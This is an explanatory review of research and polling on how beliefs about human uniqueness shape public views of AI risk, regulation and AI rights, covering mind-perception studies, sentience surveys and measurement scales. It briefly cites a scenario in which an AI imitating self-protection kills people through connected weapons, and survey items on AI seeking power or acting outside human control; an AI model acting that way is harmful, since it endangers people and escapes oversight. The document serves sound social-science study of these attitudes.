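# How beliefs about human uniqueness shape public judgments of AI risk and AI rights

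## Belief in human uniqueness and the judgments it may shape

Many people believe that humans have something no machine can have, such as feelings, free will or a soul. Many also believe that humans matter more than any other being, whatever its abilities. Psychologists and survey researchers have begun to study how these beliefs relate to public opinion on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, whether governments should regulate it, and whether an AI system could ever deserve protection for its own sake.

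Beliefs about human uniqueness may shape judgments of AI risk and AI rights because those judgments depend partly on what a person thinks a machine is. Someone who thinks a machine cannot want anything may find it hard to imagine it turning against people, and someone who thinks it cannot feel anything may conclude that it cannot be wronged. People who take pride in what only humans can do may also resent a machine that appears to do it too, whether or not they consider the machine dangerous.

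None of these inferences has to follow. In *Does AI Deserve Human Rights* (2026), the conservative editor Daniel McCarthy argued that language models feel and understand nothing, compared cruelty to a chatbot with cruelty to a toaster, and dismissed the idea of giving chatbots rights. But he also thought such a system could kill people. Having learned from human writing how conscious beings protect themselves, it might imitate them, and if someone had connected it to drones or missiles, it might remove humans with "remorseless efficiency" despite having no will of its own. So a person can firmly believe in human uniqueness and still think AI poses a high risk, though how often people hold both views is an empirical question.

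### The factual claim and the moral claim

Belief in human uniqueness is the factual claim that humans have capacities that machines lack or cannot have. People easily confuse it with human priority, the moral claim that humans count for more than other beings, even beings with similar capacities. A person can accept either claim without the other.

Someone can believe in human uniqueness while rejecting human priority. For example, the owner of a household robot that cries out when kicked may be sure that it feels nothing, yet would agree, if proved wrong, that its pain mattered as much as a person's. Someone can also accept human priority without believing in human uniqueness. A neighbour may think the robot suffers, but would still pull a human stranger out of a burning house before the robot, however much the robot suffered.

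Both characters' views resemble positions in philosophy. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, thought we should ask whether an animal can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Someone who applies that test to machines, and is convinced that machines cannot suffer, reasons like the owner.

A view close to belief in human uniqueness holds that being human is itself a reason for special concern. Its best-known defender is Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams denied that humans have any special importance from the point of view of the universe, but argued that they are more important to us, and that "it's a human being" is a reason to help someone without any further appeal to language or intelligence. To test this, Williams imagined benevolent and reasonable aliens who run peaceful societies better than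 humans do, and who propose to painlessly rid humanity of its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Williams thought that resisting them out of loyalty to the species, under the banner "Defend humanity", was a perfectly coherent ethical idea. Among critics, Peter Singer calls favouring one's own species "speciesism" and compares it to favouring one's own race. Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, and *A Sensible Speciesism* tries to answer this objection on Williams's behalf.

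This disagreement has also arisen in the AI industry. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a speciesist. Axios's *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explained that this meant caring more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk accepted the description, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Although this is Musk's account of the conversation, it is a clear case of human priority, because the two men would still disagree even if both believed the AI could feel.

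Human exceptionalism combines the factual claim with the moral one. Pope Leo XIV expressed this outlook prominently in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI (Holy See Press Office, 2026). In a passage that LaPresse (2026) quotes, he calls humanity something "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour" and says that remaining human is an urgent duty.

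According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common philosophical form of exceptionalism bases humans' moral status on their distinctive capacities. A well-known weakness of this view is that infants and people in comas lack the reasoning powers said to confer that status, and animals have many of the other proposed capacities. Someone who thinks humans count for more because only they can reason also has cause to worry when a machine seems to reason, while someone who holds Williams's view does not. Both would say yes if a survey asked whether humans are "special", so that question could not tell them apart. The scales that researchers use differ in how well they separate the two views.

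### Agency and experience

A person's impression of how much of a mind a machine has is a more immediate reaction that comes between their general beliefs about humans and their judgment of that machine. Psychologists call this mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them. *Sentient AI in robots and agents* points out that a robot is not shown to be sentient by the fact that users see feelings in it.

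Most studies of AI take their vocabulary from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. Respondents saw 13 characters two at a time and judged which of each pair was more capable of it. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a five-month-old baby, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babble.

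The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a method that finds groups of measures that rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, formed a group that they named experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, including self-control, morality and memory, formed a group that they named agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. Respondents could see a character as high in one and low in the other. They saw God, for example, as high in agency and low in experience.

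Other surveys in the set asked which of two characters deserved more punishment if both had caused a death, and which would be more painful to harm if the respondent had to harm one. Respondents tended to assign more punishment to characters they saw as having more agency, and were more reluctant to harm those they saw as having more experience. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) generalizes this pattern. It defines an agent as someone who can do good or evil and so can be blamed, and a patient as someone who can benefit or suffer and so is owed something by others. Adult humans are usually both. People protect a puppy from harm but do not blame it for injustice, and they readily blame a corporation but grant it few rights.

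The 2007 surveys did not measure perceived danger. A being that can form its own goals and act on them would presumably seem more dangerous than one that can only feel, because it could choose to do harm, while the other could do little to anyone. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this. Describing an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself) raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient (able to feel), while describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more. The two effects were hard to separate, though, because participants who read about a sentient AI also came to see it as more autonomous.

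Researchers still disagree about whether two is the right number of dimensions for mind perception. The original data gave some reason for doubt, since experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8 percent, and the supplement to the 2007 paper places consciousness almost equally on both dimensions. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There*, objected that agency lumped planning and self-control together with memory and the recognition of emotions. Using a longer list of capacities, he found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and what he called reality interaction (perceiving, remembering, communicating). Under some conditions these split into five. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) also lists a one-dimensional model, and *Perceived AGI*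 (2026) treats the number as unsettled.

The models lead to different predictions about AI. If people place minds on a single scale from none to human, anything that makes a machine seem to have more of a mind should make it seem both more dangerous and more deserving of rights. If they use two dimensions, a machine could change on one without changing on the other. Pauketat and colleagues' results fall between these predictions.

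Most AI researchers keep both dimensions, agency and experience, and ask short questions about each. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, is typical. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far generative AI systems can make plans and work towards goals, and how far they can exercise self-control. The average of these ratings was the agency score, and two more questions, on pain and pleasure, gave the experience score. People tend to credit AI with more agency than experience. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), members of the public gave AI in general 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience. If people associate agency with danger and experience with being owed something, these ratings suggest that they see AI as something that might hurt them and to which they owe rather little.

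### From belief to judgment

Four outcomes recur in this research, including perceived risk and support for regulation. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person thinks AI is, and support for regulation is whether that person wants rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured both. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and said how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The risk scale is flawed because people who expect both enormous benefits and enormous dangers have to choose the middle, the same answer as people who expect little of either.

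Moral consideration is the degree to which people treat a being's interests as mattering for its own sake. Supporting legal rights goes further, since a person may object to tormenting a robot without wanting courts to protect it. Anthis and colleagues measure moral concern for AI separately from feeling threatened by AI, and they ask about rights conditionally, for "sentient robots/AIs". This condition makes answers from believers in human uniqueness hard to interpret, because some may say yes thinking that sentient AI will never exist, while others may say no because they find the premise absurd.

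In the simplest account, a belief about humans affects how much mind a person perceives in a machine, which affects how threatened the person feels, which in turn affects their judgment about risk, rules or rights. The threat can be of two kinds. Realistic threat is the feeling that another group endangers jobs, resources, safety or survival. Identity threat is the feeling that another group undermines what makes one's own group distinctive. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, an interview study, contains a small example of the whole sequence. Some interviewees thought the ability to act independently set humans apart from everything else, and the thought of a robot with that ability made them anxious.

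Belief in human uniqueness could plausibly lower or raise the risk people see in AI. Someone who is sure that no machine can have a mind may see little mind in AI and so feel little threat from it. The same person might instead find a humanlike machine more offensive than other people do, because it intrudes on something they think belongs only to humans. *Feeling robots and human zombies* notes that thinkers since Aristotle have treated the human mind as unique, and suggests that a human-looking robot may unsettle people because it appears to have one. If both effects occur in the same population, they could cancel out, and a survey might find no correlation between belief in human uniqueness and perceived risk.

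Some routes to these judgments also skip steps. McCarthy's missile scenario, for example, involves no perceived mind. Moral consideration probably depends more directly on perceived experience than on threat.

The 2007 surveys contain an early but mixed hint that worldview affects perceived mind. Respondents with stronger religious beliefs saw more agency in God and less in a chimpanzee, a dog, a girl and a woman. The researchers reported no such difference for the robot.

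### Correlations, effect sizes and causes

A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. In Gray, Gray and Wegner's data, deserving punishment correlated more strongly with agency (*r* = 0.82) than with experience (*r* = 0.22). Reluctance to harm correlated more strongly with experience (*r* = 0.85) than with agency (*r* = 0.26).

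Correlations above 0.8 are very high for opinion research. They are so high here because the researchers averaged all respondents' answers for each of the 13 characters, then correlated those averages across the characters. The 0.82 therefore means that the characters people on average see as having more agency are also the ones they on average consider more deserving of punishment. This does not show that an individual who sees unusual agency in a robot will be unusually keen to punish it. Most AI surveys correlate the answers of individual people, which are noisier, so a correlation of 0.3 can be respectable there.

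A regression predicts one measure from several others. Its standardised coefficient (β) is expressed in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. For example, if β is 0.30 for belief in human uniqueness as a predictor of perceived risk, people who score one standard deviation higher on the belief will on average score 0.30 standard deviations higher on perceived risk than people who are alike on every other measure in the regression. Adding or removing other measures can change β considerably.

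Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, typically in an experiment, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of the higher-scoring group is above the lower group's average.

Researchers usually measure a belief by asking several questions and averaging the answers. Cronbach's alpha indicates how consistent the answers are with one another. For *k* questions whose answers vary about equally and have an average correlation of *r*, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Four questions with an average correlation of 0.5 give 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.7. A high alpha does not prove that the questionnaire measures the intended belief. A questionnaire that mixes the factual claim about humans with the moral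 one could have a very high alpha simply because people who accept one claim tend to accept the other.

We can't tell from these numbers alone whether one thing causes another. If people who see less experience in AI also grant it less moral consideration, perceived experience may be the cause. But the influence can also run the other way. In an experiment that Gray, Young and Waytz describe, participants who ate beef jerky as instructed afterwards credited cows with less mind than participants who ate cashews. People who want to use AI without moral qualms might similarly deny that it has feelings. A third factor, such as religious commitment or a general dislike of new technology, might also produce both answers.

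Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what participants see. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Because random assignment makes the groups differ on average only in the description, a difference in their later answers can be attributed to it. Belief in human uniqueness is much harder to study this way because researchers can't randomly assign a lifelong conviction. At most, they can strengthen or weaken it for a few minutes with a text.

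When an experiment varies the description of a machine and then measures both perceived mind and felt threat, it randomizes only the description. Participants who perceive more mind may also feel more threatened, but that relation is still a correlation, open to the same doubts as one found in a survey.

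## What the public thinks about AI minds, dangers and rights

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies digital minds, started the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. It is the first nationally representative survey of American opinion on sentient AI (AI that has positive and negative experiences). Anthis and colleagues' paper covers 3,500 respondents from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, and researchers have since used the data to model which attitudes are associated with support for regulation. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". The institute weights the answers to match the US census. Its agreement figures leave out people who chose "no opinion", so they somewhat overstate the share of all adults who agree.

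### Sentient AI in the AIMS survey

The newest published answers date from November and December 2024. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) reported that 17% of 1,099 adults believed sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% believed they did not, and 38% were not sure. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. These percentages are not weighted to the census.

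In the same report, support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66%, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Pauketat and her co-authors advise caution in interpreting trends across the waves. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) mentions a further wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results from either.

In 2023, one in five adults thought that some AI was already sentient, and one in ten thought that ChatGPT was. Seventy-one percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, while 38% supported legal rights for them. Sixty-three percent backed a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% backed a ban on sentient AI. The later report gives 62% for support for a ban on sentient AI in the same year. The institute ran two surveys in 2023, one about moral questions and the other about safety, and the two percentages may come from different ones.

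Between 2021 and 2023, people came to attribute more mental ability to AI, care more about its welfare and feel more threatened by it. Perceived mental ability and concern for AI welfare were already higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted. The belief that sentient AI already exists hardly changed, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period.

Fear of AI and concern for AI grew together, even though people who feel more of one tend to feel less of the other. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the safety-focused survey, which 1,099 adults took between May and July 2023. Respondents who saw AI as an existential risk also tended to feel threatened by it and to favour bans. They tended to see less mind in large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), to care less about how people treat AIs, and to trust AIs less. Average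 fear and average concern could still both rise if, for example, some people became more fearful while others became more sympathetic. The researchers call for experiments to find out whether caution reduces moral concern.

Agreement that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear relation to perceived risk or to moral concern. This is a little surprising, since ranking humans above machines seems to give humans priority, and one would expect people who hold that view to show less concern for AIs.

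The 2023 survey also shows what sort of mind people have in view. Respondents rated language models on 14 capacities, and a factor analysis put these into three groups:

- **Thinking and getting on with people**, which included being rational, being friendly with humans and understanding human values.
- **Self-direction**, which included seeking power, having motivations of one's own and choosing one's own goals.
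- **Feeling**, which consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions.

Gray, Gray and Wegner's single dimension of agency would cover most of the first two groups. Here the two groups were separate, so a person could consider a chatbot very clever but entirely without purposes of its own.

### Forecasts, protections and duties

AIMS covers only the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for comparing the public with people who build AI. It reports how 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers answered the same questions in May 2024. The researchers had all published at leading AI venues. They were self-selected, since only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, although the email revealed only that the topic related to AI.

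Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and AI researchers about subjective experience in AI, which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, a 30% chance that one would by 2034, and a 60% chance that one would by 2100. The AI researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. The two groups' timelines did not differ significantly when the team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers.

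The groups did differ on whether any AI system will ever have subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that none ever will, against 10% for the median researcher. The public's answers varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting that chance at 3% or less and another quarter at 70% or more. The people in that last quarter come closest in this survey to firm believers in human uniqueness. Some of them might still think a machine could feel in principle, but expect that nobody will build one.

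Another question bears more directly on belief in human uniqueness. Respondents said which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. Among the public, 68% said this of working as a therapist, 61% of acting as a fair judge and 56% of writing a complex book, compared with 43%, 33% and 34% of researchers. But only 33% of the public said it of running a political campaign, and 20% of accumulating vast wealth. Most people therefore seem to think that care and fairness require subjective experience, but that an AI could get rich or run a campaign without it.

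Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Fewer researchers agreed (46%), and more disagreed (25%).

Dreksler and colleagues then asked what an AI system should have or do if the respondent were confident that it had subjective experience. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered each item.

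| An AI system with subjective experience should… | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 24% | 48% |
| receive the same respect and treatment as people | 49% | 33% | 43% |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% |
| have "computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 29% | 35% |
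| have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% |
| act freely, outside the control of others | 33% | 51% | 29% |
| answer for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% |
| treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 81% |

Both groups were much more willing to give such a system duties than freedoms. More of the public supported protections than opposed them, but support for protecting the welfare of these systems was far lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Both groups were also divided on whether anyone should protect the welfare of these systems for their own sake.

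Most respondents would give an AI system at least some moral consideration without proof that it had subjective experience. The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that it did, and the median researcher 65%. The public's median estimate for 2024 was 5%, far below that threshold.

Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate AI with subjective experience immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. 85% of the public also wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now. The safeguards question didn't specify whom they should protect, so some respondents may have been thinking of the AI.

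These estimates of public opinion may be somewhat inaccurate. Dreksler and colleagues recruited through the "representative sample" setting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people recruited in the same way, alongside their usual sample from Ipsos and other panels. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. People on Prolific showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were also more likely to have had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% in the usual sample).

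Correcting for such differences does not seem to work, because demographics and experience with AI together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. If the same gap existed in May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues' results probably understate how much the American public worries about AI and how much it would do for a sentient AI. Many of the experiments on mind perception also use Prolific, so the problem extends beyond their study.

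### Danger and regulation in the polls of 2026

General opinion polls reach more people and come out more often, but they focus on danger and on what governments should do. The fullest of the autumn 2026 polls is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while a quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

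Support for rules was even higher. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. The 86% is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback, but many respondents wanted slower development anyway. Given four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until it is possible to evaluate their safety.

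Other polls from that autumn found similar views. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October. About eight in ten also wanted to keep AI under human control. Respondents of both parties worried about jobs, and few trusted either party to manage the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that a majority wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and that the public was hopeful about AI's contribution to science.

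People can want humans to keep control of AI without having a view about machine minds. They might rank humans above machines, distrust the software, or distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The harm that worried the larger group could happen even if AI had no goals or feelings.

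The remaining polls suggest that fear of AI is widespread but not very strong. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. This could mean that people do not believe what they told the pollster, that they see no way for a vote to affect the outcome, or that prices and health care feel more immediate.

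People also tend to see AI as riskier for society than for themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The share fell to 34.7% for risk to the average American and 24.1% for risk to the respondent personally. About a quarter expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial for society.

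Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked Americans whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% said it would do more harm. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called this an 11% increase since April 2025, presumably meaning percentage points. By September the share was 53%, so pessimism about daily life seems to have risen sharply and then levelled off. Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that people were using AI more as pessimism rose, so familiarity has evidently not reassured the public as a whole.

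Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. In the AIMS survey of mid-2023, more people thought AI development was too fast than thought the pace was fine or were unsure. AP-NORC's 64% suggests that this view has since become more common, but the two organisations used different samples and questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better basis for future comparisons because it asked the same core questions of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, using a panel recruited by random sampling.

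### How the wording changes the answer

Polls on whether AI threatens humanity appear to contradict each other. In 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet only 27% of voters thought extinction likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll with much the same result, which may have been the same poll.

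The samples and dates differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording. "Concerned" measures how a person feels about a possibility, and Quinnipiac's "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be very concerned and also say that extinction is unlikely. Conditions in the question matter too. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, half thought that advanced AI "developed without proper safeguards" was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity. The question left out futures in which governments or companies provide those safeguards.

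Questions about AI minds are also difficult because "AI" has no fixed meaning for respondents. In 2023, twice as many people thought that some AI was sentient as thought that ChatGPT was. People asked about "some AI" can imagine a secret laboratory or a film robot, while people asked about ChatGPT have probably used it or seen it used.

Adding the word "sentient" changes the question again. Someone asked whether AIs deserve respect may say no simply because they think existing machines feel nothing. Asking about sentient AIs removes that reason, so the 71% who agreed in AIMS that sentient AIs deserve respect may include many who would have said no about existing machines. In the safety-focused 2023 survey, Pauketat and colleagues dropped "sentient" from several items to measure its effect, but they left the comparison to later research. The surrounding questions changed too, so that comparison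 won't isolate the word's effect.

Dreksler and colleagues caution that respondents may become more sceptical about AI when a definition of subjective experience stresses pleasure and pain, which would mean that "sentience" draws lower estimates than "subjective experience". The published forecasts show the opposite. The AIMS public expects sentient AI within about five years, while the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues does not put the odds of AI with subjective experience at 50% until 2050. The question format probably affected these forecasts more than the wording did. AIMS asked people to guess a number of years, and the median in the 2023 safety survey excluded those who answered "never". Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities, which let doubtful respondents express their doubt.

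The two studies differ most on bans. In the AIMS sample from Prolific, 57% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed people on the same platform half a year earlier, and 31% agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed and the rest were neutral or didn't know. Excluding the rest, as AIMS excludes people without an opinion, raises support to about 43%. The remaining 14-point gap might come from the difference between a global ban and a national one, or from the neighbouring questions. AIMS also asked about bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which may have made respondents more willing to support a ban on sentient AI.

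"Rights" is the most troublesome word in these surveys because each respondent has to decide whether it means humane treatment, legal rights or citizenship. In AIMS, support was 71% for treating sentient AI with respect but 38% for giving it legal rights. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, support was 55% for the care people give their pets but 36% for civil and political rights, which included free expression, citizenship and voting. Most respondents would therefore treat a sentient AI somewhat like an animal, but only a minority would treat it like a citizen.

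Polls that ask about "human rights" for AI are unhelpful because they group together people who object for different reasons. People who put humans first may think human rights belong only to humans, so offering them to a machine sounds like a category mistake or an insult. They might well support a law against tormenting a sentient robot. People who believe in human uniqueness could also say no because they think a machine has no mind that could hold a right. Others may only fear that machines with the vote would outvote them.

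## How belief in human uniqueness is measured

Polls that ask only whether AI should have rights do not show which belief leads people to say no, so researchers have tried to measure the beliefs themselves. Some ask people whether they agree with statements about humans and machines. Others ask people to rate the minds of humans and of AI, and treat the difference between the two ratings as a measure of how unique people think humans are.

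### What robots will never have

The Belief in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale comes closest to measuring belief in human uniqueness. It measures how readily a person denies human features to social robots, which are designed to talk and interact with people. *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale* (Giger, Piçarra and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies that tested the scale with 1,044 Portuguese participants. Participants rated six statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Each statement begins "Even if ultrasophisticated", which discourages people from agreeing merely because today's robots are clumsy. The averages below come from the second study, which had 330 participants.

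| Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will… | Average agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|
| never be considered a human being | 5.80 |
| always be a mechanical imitation of the human being | 5.44 |
| never feel the same emotions as a human being | 5.33 |
| never have consciousness | 4.99 |
| never have morality | 4.69 |
| never use language in the same way as a human being | 4.26 |

Participants were least sure about language, and their answers varied most on that statement. The team submitted the paper in March 2023, so many participants had probably never talked to a capable chatbot, and people might be even less sure today.

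In the first study, a factor analysis of 204 people's answers put all six statements on a single dimension. That structure fitted poorly when the second study tested it on new people. Answers to the statement that a robot will never be considered human overlapped too much with answers to the statements about imitation and emotions, so the team dropped that statement. Dropping it lost little information, because almost everyone in the first study had agreed with it (the average was 6.58), and it concerns what people will call robots more than what robots can do. The remaining five statements fitted much better, although their RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.088, slightly above the common limit of 0.08.

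The five-statement version was reasonably reliable in the later studies, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.78 and 0.85. Some of that consistency may come from the wording. Agreeing with any of the statements means denying something to robots, so people who tend to agree with survey statements will score high even if they don't hold the belief. A reversed statement, such as "a robot could one day be conscious", would help to detect this. The statement about "the same emotions as a human being" is also ambiguous, because someone who expects robots to have emotions different from ours could agree with it.

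Giger and colleagues then compared the scale with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, an older questionnaire whose two parts measure dislike of robots that have human traits and discomfort at dealing with robots at all. Among 187 people, belief in human uniqueness correlated at 0.50 with the first part and 0.34 with the second. People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were also slightly more religious (*r* = 0.18) and less interested in science fiction (*r* = −0.26).

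Another study showed 100 people a video of either a plainly mechanical robot or a very humanlike one. Those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness saw less warmth in the robot (*r* = −0.34), but the relation with perceived competence was weaker and not statistically significant. People with this belief seem to doubt robots' apparent friendliness and feeling more than their usefulness.

In a sample of 100 people, those who habitually try to see things from others' points of view, an aspect of empathy, tended to score higher on belief in human uniqueness (*r* = 0.31). Giger and colleagues had predicted this. They argue that people understand others by starting from their own experience, which is little help in understanding a robot.

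The seventh study bears most directly on risk. Sixty-three people judged the development of robots with human features such as emotions, language and intelligence. Those who scored higher on human uniqueness considered it less useful (*r* = −0.36), less ethical (*r* = −0.39) and more dangerous (*r* = 0.28). If people who believe in human uniqueness felt safe because they thought machines had no minds, the correlation with danger should have been negative. But the sample was small, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49. The question was also narrow, since a person might think it reckless to build robots that simulate feelings without having any particular fear of AI otherwise.

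The claim that belief in human uniqueness matters most when a robot looks human has a similar problem. Among the 30 people who watched the humanlike robot, this belief correlated at 0.49 with feelings such as fear, disgust and threat. Among the 30 who watched the mechanical robot, the correlation was 0.15. With groups that small, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

All seven samples consisted of volunteers. In most of the studies, the researchers invited people by email and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the samples were mostly young and female. This matters for the averages because women in the second study scored higher than men (5.17 against 4.62). The correlations may also differ in the wider population, and Giger and colleagues recommend repeating the studies with representative samples and outside Western countries.

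### The crown of creation

Anthropocentrism is a broader outlook that puts humans at the centre of the world, above animals and nature as well as machines. Philosophers distinguish four strands of it, and the short version of the Anthropocentric Beliefs Scale has one statement for each. In *Barriers of Human and Nonhuman Agents' Integration in Positive Hybrid Systems*, Fortuna, Łysiak and colleagues (2022) gave these statements to 364 Polish speakers recruited online.

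The finalistic statement is that man is the last link in evolution or, in religious terms, "the crown of creation". The metaphysical statement is that man is unique and special in the universe. The epistemological statement is that only humans can know the world objectively. The axiological statement, which concerns value, is that the good of humans comes before the needs of any other creature.

A person could accept any of these and reject the rest. For example, a biologist might consider humans the only animals capable of objective knowledge and still think that a whale's suffering matters as much as a human's. In practice, answers to the four tend to correlate, and the team treated anthropocentrism as one dimension based on earlier research. That research also linked anthropocentrism to a conservative worldview, right-wing authoritarianism and the importance of religion in a person's life.

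Alpha was 0.84 in this sample, which for four statements corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.57 between them. This is high enough to justify adding up the answers, but many people could still agree strongly with one statement and disagree with another, and the total score would not show it.

Anthropocentrism correlated at 0.22 with dislike of robots that have human traits and at 0.29 with discomfort at dealing with robots. Both correlations are lower than those for Giger's scale, perhaps because none of the four anthropocentrism statements mentions a machine. Giger's statements and the questionnaire on attitudes toward robots are both about robots, so people who dislike robots may score high on both for that reason alone.

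Fortuna and colleagues also measured anxiety about learning to use AI, fear of humanlike AI, and fear of AI's expansion, mostly that it would replace people and make them dependent. The two fears partly accounted for the link between anthropocentrism and attitudes toward robots, but anxiety about learning did not. The researchers concluded that anthropocentric people are especially sensitive to technology that threatens humans' rank.

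Their figures support this reading only weakly. Anthropocentrism predicted anxiety about learning to use AI just as well as it predicted the other two kinds of anxiety (β was about 0.16 for each), so anthropocentric people seem a little more anxious about AI in general. Anthropocentrism explained only about 3 percent of the variation in each kind of anxiety. Fear of humanlike AI is also so similar to dislike of humanlike robots that it is hard to say that one explains the other.

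### Accepting AI as a colleague

The AGAWA scale measures attitudes toward generative AI as a potential workplace associate, which belief in human uniqueness might affect. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, developed it with 296 students at Polish universities. They started with eight statements and kept the four that formed a coherent group. These say that companies using generative AI will gain an advantage, that companies should use it as much as the law allows, that it will support the respondent's own work, and that using it at work raises no moral objection. The scale's alpha was 0.80. Nine experts judged whether the statements fitted the topic, and at least seven approved each one.

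One of the rejected statements was that generative AI will not surpass human intellectual abilities in the respondent's lifetime. Of all the statements on the original list, it is the closest to a belief in human uniqueness. Students' answers to it correlated with their answers about whether AI threatened their jobs, but not with their acceptance of AI as a help at work.

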